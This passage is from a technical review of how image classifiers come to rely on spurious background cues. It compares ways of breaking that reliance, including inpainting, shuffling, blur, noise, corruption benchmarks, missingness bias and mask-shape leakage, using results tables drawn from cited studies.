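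The Waterbirds failures are harder to explain. A network could satisfy the label-removing loss by learning to recognise patches of static, without changing how it treats scenery behind a real bird. That would explain why noise and shuffling didn't help, but not a drop of three or four points. It also wouldn't explain why grey did better, since a grey patch should be just as easy to recognise. The adversarial edit leaves the sea looking like sea, so the background still predicts the label in the edited copies. That could explain why the edit didn't help, but not why it made results worse.

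Chang and colleagues conclude that label-removing edits work best when the filling looks natural. In their 2021 experiment, inpainting was the best way to remove the object on both ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. However, they did not measure how natural the fillings looked, and flat grey did as well as tiled scenery on Waterbirds. An earlier paper that inspired some of the fillings, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), offers indirect support. It masked random pixels in 1,000 images and found that two generative fillings left a classifier's probability for the correct class higher than simpler fillings did. Because random holes leave much of the object in place, this shows that generative fillings disturb a classifier less, but doesn't show that they are better at removing an object.

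The three datasets differ in their number of classes, in how their test backgrounds came about and in how well the GAN suits their photographs. The experiment varied all of these at once, so it can't identify which difference reversed the ranking of the fillings. The results do show that a ranking from one dataset can fail on another, and that a sensible-sounding edit can make a model more dependent on the background.

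Chang and colleagues recommend shuffling or noise for background edits, and generally advise trying every filling to see what works. Trying them all only helps if the validation images include changed backgrounds. On Waterbirds photographs with matching backgrounds, the model trained with shuffled objects scored 98.1 percent and the one trained with adversarial backgrounds scored 98.2. The model trained with inpainted objects scored 95.2, the lowest of any single filling, so anyone choosing by ordinary accuracy would have rejected it, even though it was the best of them once the backgrounds were flipped.

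### Less reliance on the background or better recognition of the object

Accuracy on changed backgrounds can rise because a model uses the background less or because it recognises objects better. The other ImageNet-9 tests help to distinguish these explanations. The gap column below shows the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. The last column shows how many percentage points the probability of the new background's class rises between the original photograph and the Mixed-Next image of the same object. Chang and colleagues report this rise for only some of the models.

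| Edit | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Rise in background's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 10.1 |
| Object: tiled over | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 12.3 | not reported |
| Object: inpainted | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Background: shuffled | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Background: adversarial | 82.6 | 70.6 | 51.6 | 19.0 | not reported |
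| Best combination | 81.9 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |

Shuffling the background improved accuracy by 5.6 points on Mixed-Rand, but also by 2.8 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still indicates the correct class. About half of its benefit therefore seems to be a general improvement. Of the single fillings, shuffling gave the most accurate model, but not the one least affected by a change of background. Inpainting the object reduced the rise in the background's class more than shuffling did, from 10.1 points to 7.4, but improved accuracy less. The larger reduction is expected, because the inpainting loss directly trains the model to lower a class's probability when only that class's scenery is present.

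The gap can be misleading on its own. The model trained with tiled objects has the smallest gap in the table, but only because its accuracy fell more on Mixed-Same than on Mixed-Rand.

Chang and colleagues suggest that label-keeping copies help in general because they give the model more images that contain objects. They did not run a control that added the same number of copies with edits unrelated to the background. Their copies with adversarial backgrounds are close to such a control because they also keep the object intact, and these copies raised accuracy on Mixed-Next by only 0.4 points. The number of images with objects is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit, and how the background is changed probably matters too.

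Neither controlled dataset includes backgrounds from another class, which would be the most informative comparison because no other filling here puts real but mismatched scenery behind the object. Only the camera-trap experiment uses them. Xiao and colleagues had already trained a network entirely on Mixed-Rand images, and it scored 22.3 points higher in accuracy on Mixed-Next than a network trained on the originals. Their training and test images were made by the same cut-and-paste method, so part of that gain may come from familiarity with the format.

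### Looking at the object and getting it right

Saliency maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to a model's output, seem to offer another way to check whether a model uses the object. Chang and colleagues computed these maps for all their models, measured how well the scores separated object pixels from background pixels, and compared this measure of focus with accuracy.

Across models, focus on the object was weakly related to accuracy. It explained 40 percent of the variation in accuracy on Mixed-Next (R² = 0.4), 16 percent on camera traps at new locations, 8 percent on Waterbirds with flipped backgrounds and less than 1 percent on Waterbirds with matching backgrounds.

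In individual models, the focus score and accuracy did not always rise together. On Waterbirds, inpainting the object raised accuracy on flipped backgrounds by 9.5 points but barely changed the focus score (48.8 to 48.4). A very strong gradient penalty raised the focus score to 57.7, the highest in that comparison, but lowered accuracy to 72.4 percent, the lowest. On ImageNet-9, a model trained with a strong gradient penalty and one trained on shuffled backgrounds had nearly the same focus score (61.2 and 61.6), but their accuracy on Mixed-Next was 45.9 and 53.3 percent.

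The strongly penalised models are among the outliers that weaken the correlation, so the R² values depend partly on which models were compared. Those models also show why a saliency map is a poor substitute for a conflict test. The gradient penalty makes them less sensitive to small changes in background pixels, but a conflict test makes a large change, such as replacing a forest with a lake.

### Later uses of the same fillings

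Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation*, reuse the formulas, the label-removing loss and the fillings, but add the edited images to a small, separate set of images rather than to the main training set. A small second network adjusts the classifier's raw class scores for each training image, and they tune this network so that the classifier does well on the separate set.

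All eight single fillings helped on versions of CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, in which some classes had up to 100 times as many training images as others. With ten classes and the strongest imbalance, error rates ranged from 18.3 to 19.7 percent, compared with 21.9 percent for the same method without edits. The ranking of the fillings again depended on the data. Backgrounds from other classes were the worst of the four background fillings with ten classes and the best with a hundred. These tests do not deliberately change the backgrounds, so they measure general accuracy more than invariance.

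On Waterbirds, Zhou and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.8 percent with edits and 90.1 percent without. The edits added little there, probably because the separate set already contained ten images from each of the four combinations of bird and background. In a harder test of the original method, Roder and Schweighofer removed every mismatched bird from the training data. The method still reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.1 percent, compared with 33.4 percent for ordinary training.

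## Blur and noise: making a cue harder to read

Blur and added noise leave the scenery faintly visible and still linked to the label, unlike the noise that Chang and colleagues used to replace backgrounds. In the linear example above, halving the cue's strength barely helped. Neural networks might behave differently, and a few experiments test this directly. More studies address the related question of whether a network that has learned to cope with one kind of degradation can cope with others.

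### What blur and noise do to an image

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Waves that repeat every few pixels have a high spatial frequency and make up edges and fine texture. Slower waves make up broad areas of colour and shade. In a Gaussian blur, the weights in the average over neighbouring pixels follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The averaging cancels peaks against troughs, so a wave that repeats every L pixels keeps only this fraction of its strength:

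exp(−2π²σ² / L²)

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, with σ = 2 at the strongest setting. That blur leaves less than 1 percent of the strength of a brightness pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, but 93 percent of the strength of a change in brightness that spans the whole photograph.

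Additive noise gives every pixel its own random error. The noise has equal energy at all frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their energy at low ones, so noise hides fine detail first. Broad areas of colour remain readable because the errors average out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average over a patch of 16 by 16 pixels is off by only about 0.02. A network that computes such averages can still tell a blue background from a green one.

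Whether these edits hide a cue therefore depends on the cue. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* argues for blur using the example of cow photographs, most of which also contain grass. In black and white, grass is mainly fine texture. Smoothing makes that texture harder to learn, so features of the cow can dominate. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that the cow stays recognizable under a blur that hides the grass. Blur is less suited to Waterbirds, where much of the cue is broad colour and blurring the whole photograph would obscure the birds' bills and feet before it hid the sea.

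People also can't reliably judge by eye what a network can read from an image. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. Accuracy was above 30 percent with only the lowest frequencies left, even though the photographs looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50 percent when the filter left only high frequencies, which form patterns that people can barely see.

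### A degraded cue compared with an unreliable one

Park and colleagues compared degrading the input with making the cue less reliable. In their main experiment, they laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph. The texture matched the photograph's class with probability p and otherwise came from a different class. With K classes, the information that the texture carries about the label, in bits, is

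I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

For ten classes this is 0 at p = 0.10, 1.7 at p = 0.75 and 3.3 at p = 1. The formula does not include image quality, so blurring the photographs reduces what a network can learn from the texture only as far as it makes the ten textures hard to tell apart.

They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each of seven fixed representations of the images (the raw pixels and the internal features of six pretrained networks). The table gives percentages averaged over the seven representations and three random seeds. "Texture chosen" is how often the probe picked the texture's class on conflict images.

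| Training images | Accuracy, texture matches | Accuracy, texture conflicts | Texture chosen | Accuracy, texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 65.9 |
| p = 0.25 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 | 66.1 |
| p = 0.50 | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 65.7 |
| p = 0.75 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| p = 1 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 35.6 |
| p = 1, degraded | 83.6 | 5.6 | 77.3 | 12.9 |

Degrading the images did not help. With a perfect cue, accuracy on conflict images was 5.6 percent after training on degraded images and 11.4 percent after training on clear ones. It was 56.9 percent when the texture matched the label only by chance. On a similar test with handwritten digits, degradation helped slightly, raising conflict accuracy from 0.5 to 3.8 percent, but making the cue match the label only by chance raised it to 58.9 percent.

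Probes on one of the pretrained networks, a vision transformer, were about equally accurate on matching images with p = 0.50 (89.4 percent) and with a degraded perfect cue (89.1 percent). On conflict images, they scored 72.5 percent with p = 0.50 but only 3.7 percent with the degraded perfect cue, so low overall accuracy does not explain the failure.

The experiment's implications for blur are less certain because the article's main text does not specify how Park and colleagues degraded the training images. It describes the procedure only for one set of test images, made to check whether texture alone can drive a prediction. For those, they lowered the photograph's resolution, blurred it, reduced its contrast, and then mixed 10 percent of the result with 90 percent texture. If they degraded the training images in a similar way, the object lost more detail than the texture did, and the probe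 had little besides texture to learn from. The 12.9 percent in the table's last column fits this reading, since it is close to the 10 percent that guessing would give. The result is good evidence that degrading an image is no substitute for decorrelating its cue, but it does not measure the effect of blurring only the cue.

Park and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating the experiment with fainter and stronger textures, from an overlay strength of 0.15 to 0.50 (the table uses 0.35). With a perfect cue, accuracy on conflict images was 28.2 percent for the faintest texture and 7.8 percent for the strongest, so weakening the cue did help. But accuracy with the strongest texture rose to 38.3 percent when the texture was wrong a quarter of the time (p = 0.75), so making the cue less reliable helped more than making it fainter. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the fainter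 texture, because the test images seem to have had the same overlay strength as the training images, and a faint texture is less distracting at test time.

Small networks trained from scratch to recognise four shapes covered in four textures showed the same contrast. Ordinary training gave a convolutional network 89.4 percent accuracy on matching images and 5.6 percent on conflict images. When training began with random textures, the scores were 87.7 and 81.2 percent. A small transformer trained in the ordinary way reached 3.8 percent on conflict images, so the problem is not limited to convolutional networks.

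### How later training undoes the invariance

Developers often fine-tune a trained network on new data, which may contain the old shortcut. Park and colleagues tested the effect of this by training two networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuning them on images in which the texture strongly predicted the class. With p = 0.10 in the initial training, the networks averaged 30.5 percent accuracy on conflict images and chose the texture's class 6.8 percent of the time. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the data), accuracy fell to 4.7 percent and the networks chose the texture's class 82.7 percent of the time. After 48 epochs they chose it every time, regardless of the initial value of p.

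The collapse was slower on handwritten digits. After initial training with p = 0.25 and one epoch of fine-tuning, a small convolutional network still scored 63.3 percent on conflict images, and a small attention-based network scored 95.4 percent. The shape of a digit is probably easier to extract than the object in a tiny photograph, which would let the networks use shape instead of texture. In the frozen-probe experiment on digits, the representations that made shape easy for a probe to read also did best on conflict images after training with an unreliable texture.

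Unsurprisingly, the invariance disappears. Relying on the texture lowers the training loss on the new images, and the loss does not reward the network for continuing to ignore the texture. Park and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep the cue unreliable throughout fine-tuning.

Freezing part of a network may help against noise and blur, but it would not by itself stop the network from returning to a shortcut. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of robustness that happens without a planted shortcut. Early in ordinary training, a network's first layers respond similarly to clean and corrupted images, but the similarity declines as training goes on. Freezing those layers partway through raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.2 to 42.5 percent. Accuracy reached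 43.1 percent when the layers were reset to an earlier state and training then continued slowly. In the texture experiment, however, probes trained on completely frozen networks still learned to follow a perfect cue.

### From one degradation to another

Most studies of blur and noise don't use a planted cue. Researchers degrade the whole photograph, bird and background alike, and check whether the network still labels it correctly. These experiments show how far a network generalises from the alterations in its training data to others, but they cannot show whether it has stopped using the background.

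In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on one image distortion generalised very little to others. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on photographs in 16 broad classes, with a different distortion for each network. Each network did better than human observers on its own distortion. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and did harm in others. The most striking failure was between uniform noise, which shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one stayed close to chance on the other.

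Adding more kinds of distortion to the training data did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two noises. Each did well on the eight distortions it trained on, but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70 percent.

Yin and colleagues found broader effects, both helpful and harmful. They added mild Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 training images and tested on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies artificial corruptions to the test photographs at five strengths. The table shows some of their results as percent accuracy. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that other researchers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark includes them.

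| Test corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 85 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 81 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |
| Average over all corruptions | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Their explanation is that noise training makes a network less sensitive to high spatial frequencies and more dependent on low ones. This helps when a corruption mostly disturbs fine detail, as random noise does, and hurts when it mostly disturbs brightness across large areas, as fog and reduced contrast do. They tested this by adding disturbances of equal size at different frequencies. When the disturbance contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. At high frequencies,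 the noise-trained network did far better.

The same shift in sensitivity implies that noise training would push a network away from spurious cues made of fine texture and towards those made of broad colour, such as a blue sea. No experiment here tests this directly.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, met the same trade-off with a different method. They penalised rapid variation in the output of a network's first layer:

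Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

where x(i, j) is the output at row i and column j. Added to a strong augmentation method, the penalty cut the average error on corrupted images from 40.9 to 35.9 percent, but raised the error on clean images from 11.8 to 14.8 and made results worse on fog, brightness and contrast. Their way round this was to train one network for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones and average the predictions, which improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

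Yin and colleagues showed that frequency does not explain everything. When they trained on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. A frequency profile records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, so the noise looked like random blotches of brightness rather than a veil over a scene. Yin and colleagues also suspect that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore, because they carry so much of the information in photographs.

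The two studies seem to disagree about whether noise training transfers to other kinds of noise. Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise, the family that includes salt-and-pepper, from 54 to 83 percent, whereas Geirhos and colleagues saw almost no transfer from uniform noise to salt-and-pepper. Differences in set-up could explain this. Yin and colleagues used faint noise on colour photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues added much stronger noise to grey photographs at 30 percent of their normal contrast. A network trained on the grey photographs could learn to recognise objects specifically in grey, low-contrast static, which would be little use elsewhere. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

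### Measuring how similar two alterations are

If transfer depends on similarity, a measure of similarity should predict it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built such a measure. They describe an alteration t by its average effect on the internal features of a network that had no special training against corruption:

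f(t) = average over images x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

where g(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. Two alterations are similar if they move these features in similar directions by similar amounts. The Minimal Sample Distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then

MSD = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖

where A is a large sample of alterations from the training scheme and c ranges over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the closest training alteration and ignores the rest.

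The measure uses the minimum distance between training and test alterations, rather than the average, because of an experiment with mixed training data. Networks were trained on different proportions of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested on impulse noise. The average distance grew steadily as the share of impulse noise in training fell, but the error stayed low until that share was almost zero. A few training examples close to the test alteration were enough to keep the error low, and the minimum distance reflects this.

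To see whether the distance predicts errors, they took nine common transformations, five geometric and four involving colour, and trained a network on each of the 512 (2⁹) subsets. They tested each network on the 15 corruptions in their version of CIFAR-10-C and compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by error. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 means identical rankings.

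Only the appearance of the images explains some of the matches. Solarizing, which inverts bright tones, reduced the distance to impulse noise because both put bright pixels in unexpected places. Sideways shifts reduced the distance to motion blur because the schemes sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of one photograph, which looks like a blur. Removing the exact test corruptions from the training data, a common precaution, does not prevent this overlap.

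The measure predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness, and it placed one new kind of noise far from impulse noise even though the two are conceptually similar.

Mintun and colleagues then used the feature space to build a harder test of generalisation. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns, and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, the larger counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. They adjusted the strengths so that a network with standard training would make about as many errors on both sets. The table shows percent error on each set. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows each method's improvement over standard training, in percentage points, on the old set and on the new one.

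| Training edits | ImageNet-C error | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Change | Lead over standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | |
| AutoAugment (tuned mixture) | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (style transfer) | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 | 5.7, then 1.9 |
| AugMix (blends of transformed copies) | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 8.9, then 5.3 |
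| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| ANT (noise chosen to cause errors) | 48.8 | 53.9 | +5.1 | 9.3, then 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (distortion by altered image networks) | 46.6 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 11.5, then 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the dissimilar corruptions. Five robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so these corruptions are probably not harder in general. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed similarly on the original benchmark, but Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its lead on the dissimilar corruptions, while AugMix kept 60 percent.

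The rise in error can be misleading on its own. Error for DeepAugment with AugMix rose by 7.3 points, the same as for Patch Gaussian, yet DeepAugment with AugMix remained the most accurate method on the new corruptions by a clear margin. The results also depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Without two of the ten, a noise pattern and a checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3 and 57.2 percent, against 57.4 for standard training.

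### Where transfer does work

The same studies also give good evidence that training on degraded images helps when the training edits resemble what the network will meet. Yin and colleagues left out one of the benchmark's corruptions at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary training on 12 of the 13 corruptions they tested. It reached 90 percent on impulse noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found 11 to 14 percent on a noise left out of training. The most likely reason for the difference is that two other kinds of fine-grained noise, shot and speckle, remained in the training set, although the corruptions were also milder. *DARA* (2026), which studies the recognition of individual animals in photographs, adds small correction modules to a network and trains them on corrupted images. This improved recognition under corruptions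 absent from training on all four datasets tested.

Degrading a small share of the training images is often enough to make a network much more accurate on images degraded in the same way. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues replaced between 5 and 100 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images with degraded copies and repeated each run ten times. When salt-and-pepper noise covered a fifth of the pixels in every test image, a network trained on clean images was about 25 percent accurate. Degrading 10 to 20 percent of the training images in the same way raised accuracy to about 91 percent. For the strongest blur, accuracy rose from about 20 percent to more than 80 percent. They tested only on the degradation used in training, so the results don't show whether the benefit extends to others.

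A few edited copies should not be expected to remove a spurious cue as well. A network can learn to recognise both noisy and clean images because the two tasks don't conflict. But using a cue conflicts with ignoring it whenever the two lead to different labels, and the cue remains useful on the unedited majority of images. The texture experiment by Park and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. For the probes, having the wrong texture on a quarter of the training images recovered about three quarters of the benefit of full decorrelation, measured by accuracy on conflict images. For networks trained from scratch, it recovered less than a third (8.8 percent accuracy, compared with 30.5 for full decorrelation and 0 for a perfect cue).

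Broad mixtures do better than single degradations because they are more likely to contain something close to a new corruption. AutoAugment improved on ordinary training for all but one of the corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested, without the losses on fog and contrast that came from training with noise. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar transformations to a scheme raised the error much less than adding a few similar ones lowered it, so breadth does little harm. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined computer-generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment, which applies a random transformation to each image, and reached 93.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Some other augmentation methods did not combine well with theirs, so a mixture still needs testing. Their score is also on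 the familiar benchmark and does not show how the network would do on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar.

### Large pretrained models

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests generalisation for models trained on photographs from across the web, because images with similar blur, noise and compression are easy to find in LAION, a large web collection used for training. Good scores on ImageNet-C could simply result from training on similar images.

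A model that recognises blurred scenes well after this kind of training should also recognise a blurred background. Blurring the sea behind a gull is therefore likely to hide that cue less effectively from a large pretrained model than from a small network trained on clean photographs. This is an inference from the robustness results, and a conflict test after fine-tuning on blurred backgrounds could check it.

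Models are still vulnerable to some image alterations. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 49 types of alteration, in 133 settings overall. The amount of visible damage was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. On a benchmark of mainly visual questions, a severe reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image and from elastic distortion. Removing the image entirely lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

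Saxena and colleagues found that models often handled compression well, but Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, reported sharp losses from both JPEG compression and motion blur. Saxena and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while Velayuthan and Tavakkoli's tests included captioning, where a small misreading can change the caption's wording and therefore its score. The studies also used different models and corruption strengths, so the disagreement may have little to do with compression itself.

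To get alterations that really were new, Li and colleagues designed six that rarely appear on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from bent vertical strips or from a mosaic of other pictures. Accuracy varied widely across 58 models. One large vision transformer got 99.8 percent of ordinary photographs right in a 16-class task, but only 51.2 percent with vertical strips, 45.2 percent with mosaics and 24.6 percent when stickers covered parts of the image. Fine-tuning on these distortions raised the three scores to 93.6, 80.6 and 67.4 percent, with hardly any loss on ordinary photographs. Much of the gap therefore depended on what the training data contained, as in the older experiments on noise.

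Even without that fine-tuning, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most of the distortions. Li and colleagues think the models did so partly by using many cues, probably including the background. A model can thus become more robust to damaged images by making better use of the background, which is the opposite of what someone training it to ignore the background would want.

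## Erasing, inpainting and editing whole objects

Blur and noise weaken a cue but leave it in the picture. Removing an object should eliminate the cue, which is useful when the cue is a second object, such as the monitor behind most keyboards in office photographs. But removal usually leaves evidence of what was there, which a network can learn from.

### What each step of a removal leaves behind

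Suppose a developer wants a classifier to recognise keyboards without relying on monitors. They mask the monitor, delete the masked pixels, fill the hole and label the new image.

A mask that follows the monitor closely leaves a monitor-shaped hole. A wider mask or a plain rectangle hides the monitor's outline better but may cover part of the keyboard. *Inpainting-Driven Mask Optimization for Object Removal* (2024) reports that the mask's boundary can stay visible after inpainting, and that small changes in the mask's shape noticeably change what the inpainter generates.

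Deleting the pixels leaves a flat black or grey patch. An inpainter fills it with plausible content, but if the erased object was a monitor on a desk, that content may be another monitor. In an example from *ObjectDrop* (2024), a standard inpainter replaced the object with a different one. According to Wei, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *OmniEraser*, this happens because such models have only the area around the hole to work from. Training data can make the problem worse. More than half of the photographs in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, contain a person, and *Task-Decoupled Image Inpainting Framework for Class-specific Object Remover* (2024) suggests that fine-tuning on such data teaches some inpainters to restore objects instead of removing them.

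Even a convincing fill can contain statistical traces of the inpainting process. Most current inpainters compress the whole photograph, edit the compressed version and decode the result. *DinoLizer* (2025) explains that the decoder leaves traces across the whole image and the generator leaves more inside the hole. Pasting the original pixels back around the hole would remove the decoder's traces there, but it would create a border between original and decoded pixels.

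Shadows and reflections usually lie outside the mask, so they often remain after the object is erased. Wei and colleagues addressed this by filming scenes with a fixed camera and pairing frames with and without an object. Their masks cover the object but not its shadow, so the inpainter has to learn to remove both. Newer methods still have this problem. *DORS* (2026) lists leftover shadows and reflections among its failures, and *BeyondMasks* (2026) adds dust trails and disturbed water in video.

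Erasing the monitor from an image should remove the label "monitor" and leave "keyboard". A network can get "keyboard" right by recognising the keyboard, or by treating a monitor-shaped patch or a leftover shadow as if it were the monitor. Training rewards both equally, but only recognising the keyboard helps with an unedited photograph without a monitor.

### Black patches and missingness bias

A flat patch can also mislead a network that has never trained on one. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that when they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most predictions had little to do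 with the original ones. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, because the errors come from what replaces the missing content rather than from its loss.

A vision transformer of similar size did much better. It cuts an image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position. Its attention layers accept any set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the unwanted ones without replacing them. A convolutional network doesn't allow this because it slides its filters over a complete grid and needs a value at every point. With tokens missing, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

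That comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the ResNet-50 and changed only the method of removal. In their method, each layer ignores the removed region except for a thin margin, which it fills with averages of the neighbouring values. Averaged over all amounts of removal, accuracy was 18 percent with black squares, 24 percent with grey squares and 58 percent with the new method. Black squares lowered accuracy more when placed at random than when they covered the most important regions first (18 against 34 percent accuracy), apparently because scattered squares look more like a crossword.

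Where in the network the cue is removed also matters. Wang and Lu replaced a network's internal features at the cue's location with features from a matched image without the cue. This largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in late layers, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Dropping tokens at the input avoids this problem.

The ResNet's predictions also became much more stable when Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the squares from each training image. The model learned invariance to black squares in random positions. Unlike a patch that follows an object's outline, these squares carry no information about what they cover.

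### Outlines that give away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much an outline can reveal. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. With I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is everything the filled image reveals about the class. On the right, the first term is what the image adds for someone who knows the mask, and the second is what the mask reveals by itself. The last term is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled image. If the filling is one constant colour, the mask can be read off the image, so the last term is zero and does not offset the class information leaked by the mask.

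Masks can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, and it reached almost 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 percent for full images. Their masks marked the pixels that mattered most to an existing classifier, so the outline of a whole object might reveal less. They also proposed a filling that is harder to detect, which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (one sixth for each direct neighbour, one twelfth for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. A small network trained to spot filled pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a constant colour, and many more with this filling.

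Training on grey patches does not seem to fully solve the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 that had seen many of them in training. They hid each object behind a mask of its own shape, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the mask's area and colour but removed any useful outline. The network generally coped well with grey areas, but for classes such as sunglasses and megalith it still seemed to recognise the object from the shape of the mask. Moving the quarters can uncover part of the object, so comparing methods of removal is more informative than any single score.

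Varying the mask's outline during training helps prevent its shape from revealing the class. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) trained a network to select which parts of an image a digit classifier received. The images also contained four plain rectangles, and the network learned to encode the digit in which rectangles it revealed, often hiding the digit itself. Accuracy was about 99 percent, but fell to about 33 percent for some digits when random transparent rectangles altered the masks. After training with such random changes, average accuracy stayed above 93 percent.

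### Traces that predict the label

An inpainter's fingerprint does little damage if it appears equally often with every label. The trouble is that developers add edited images where the data are thin, which links the fingerprint to the label. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, illustrate this with waterbirds. Suppose someone adds synthetic images to the Waterbirds training set until each of the four groups has 3,498 images, the size of the largest. The group sizes given earlier then imply these proportions of waterbirds:

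| Images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 2% | 85% |
| Synthetic | 100% | 42% |
| Together | 50% | 50% |

The background alone no longer predicts the bird, but the background and the fingerprint together predict it very well. For example, every synthetic image with a land background shows a waterbird.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images can never completely remove this kind of association, because the background still predicts the label among the real images. The theorem concerns what a network could learn, and it matters only if the network can tell real images from synthetic ones.

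Their remedy is to train first on a balanced set of synthetic images and then on real images, so that the two never appear together. Across three datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 20 percent over the best earlier methods. Training on the real images can bring the old shortcut back, so they combine this stage with methods that give more weight to rare groups. Inpainting a random patch in the unedited photographs too would be a further precaution, because it would make the fingerprint less informative.

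### Removing context objects from COCO and ADE20K

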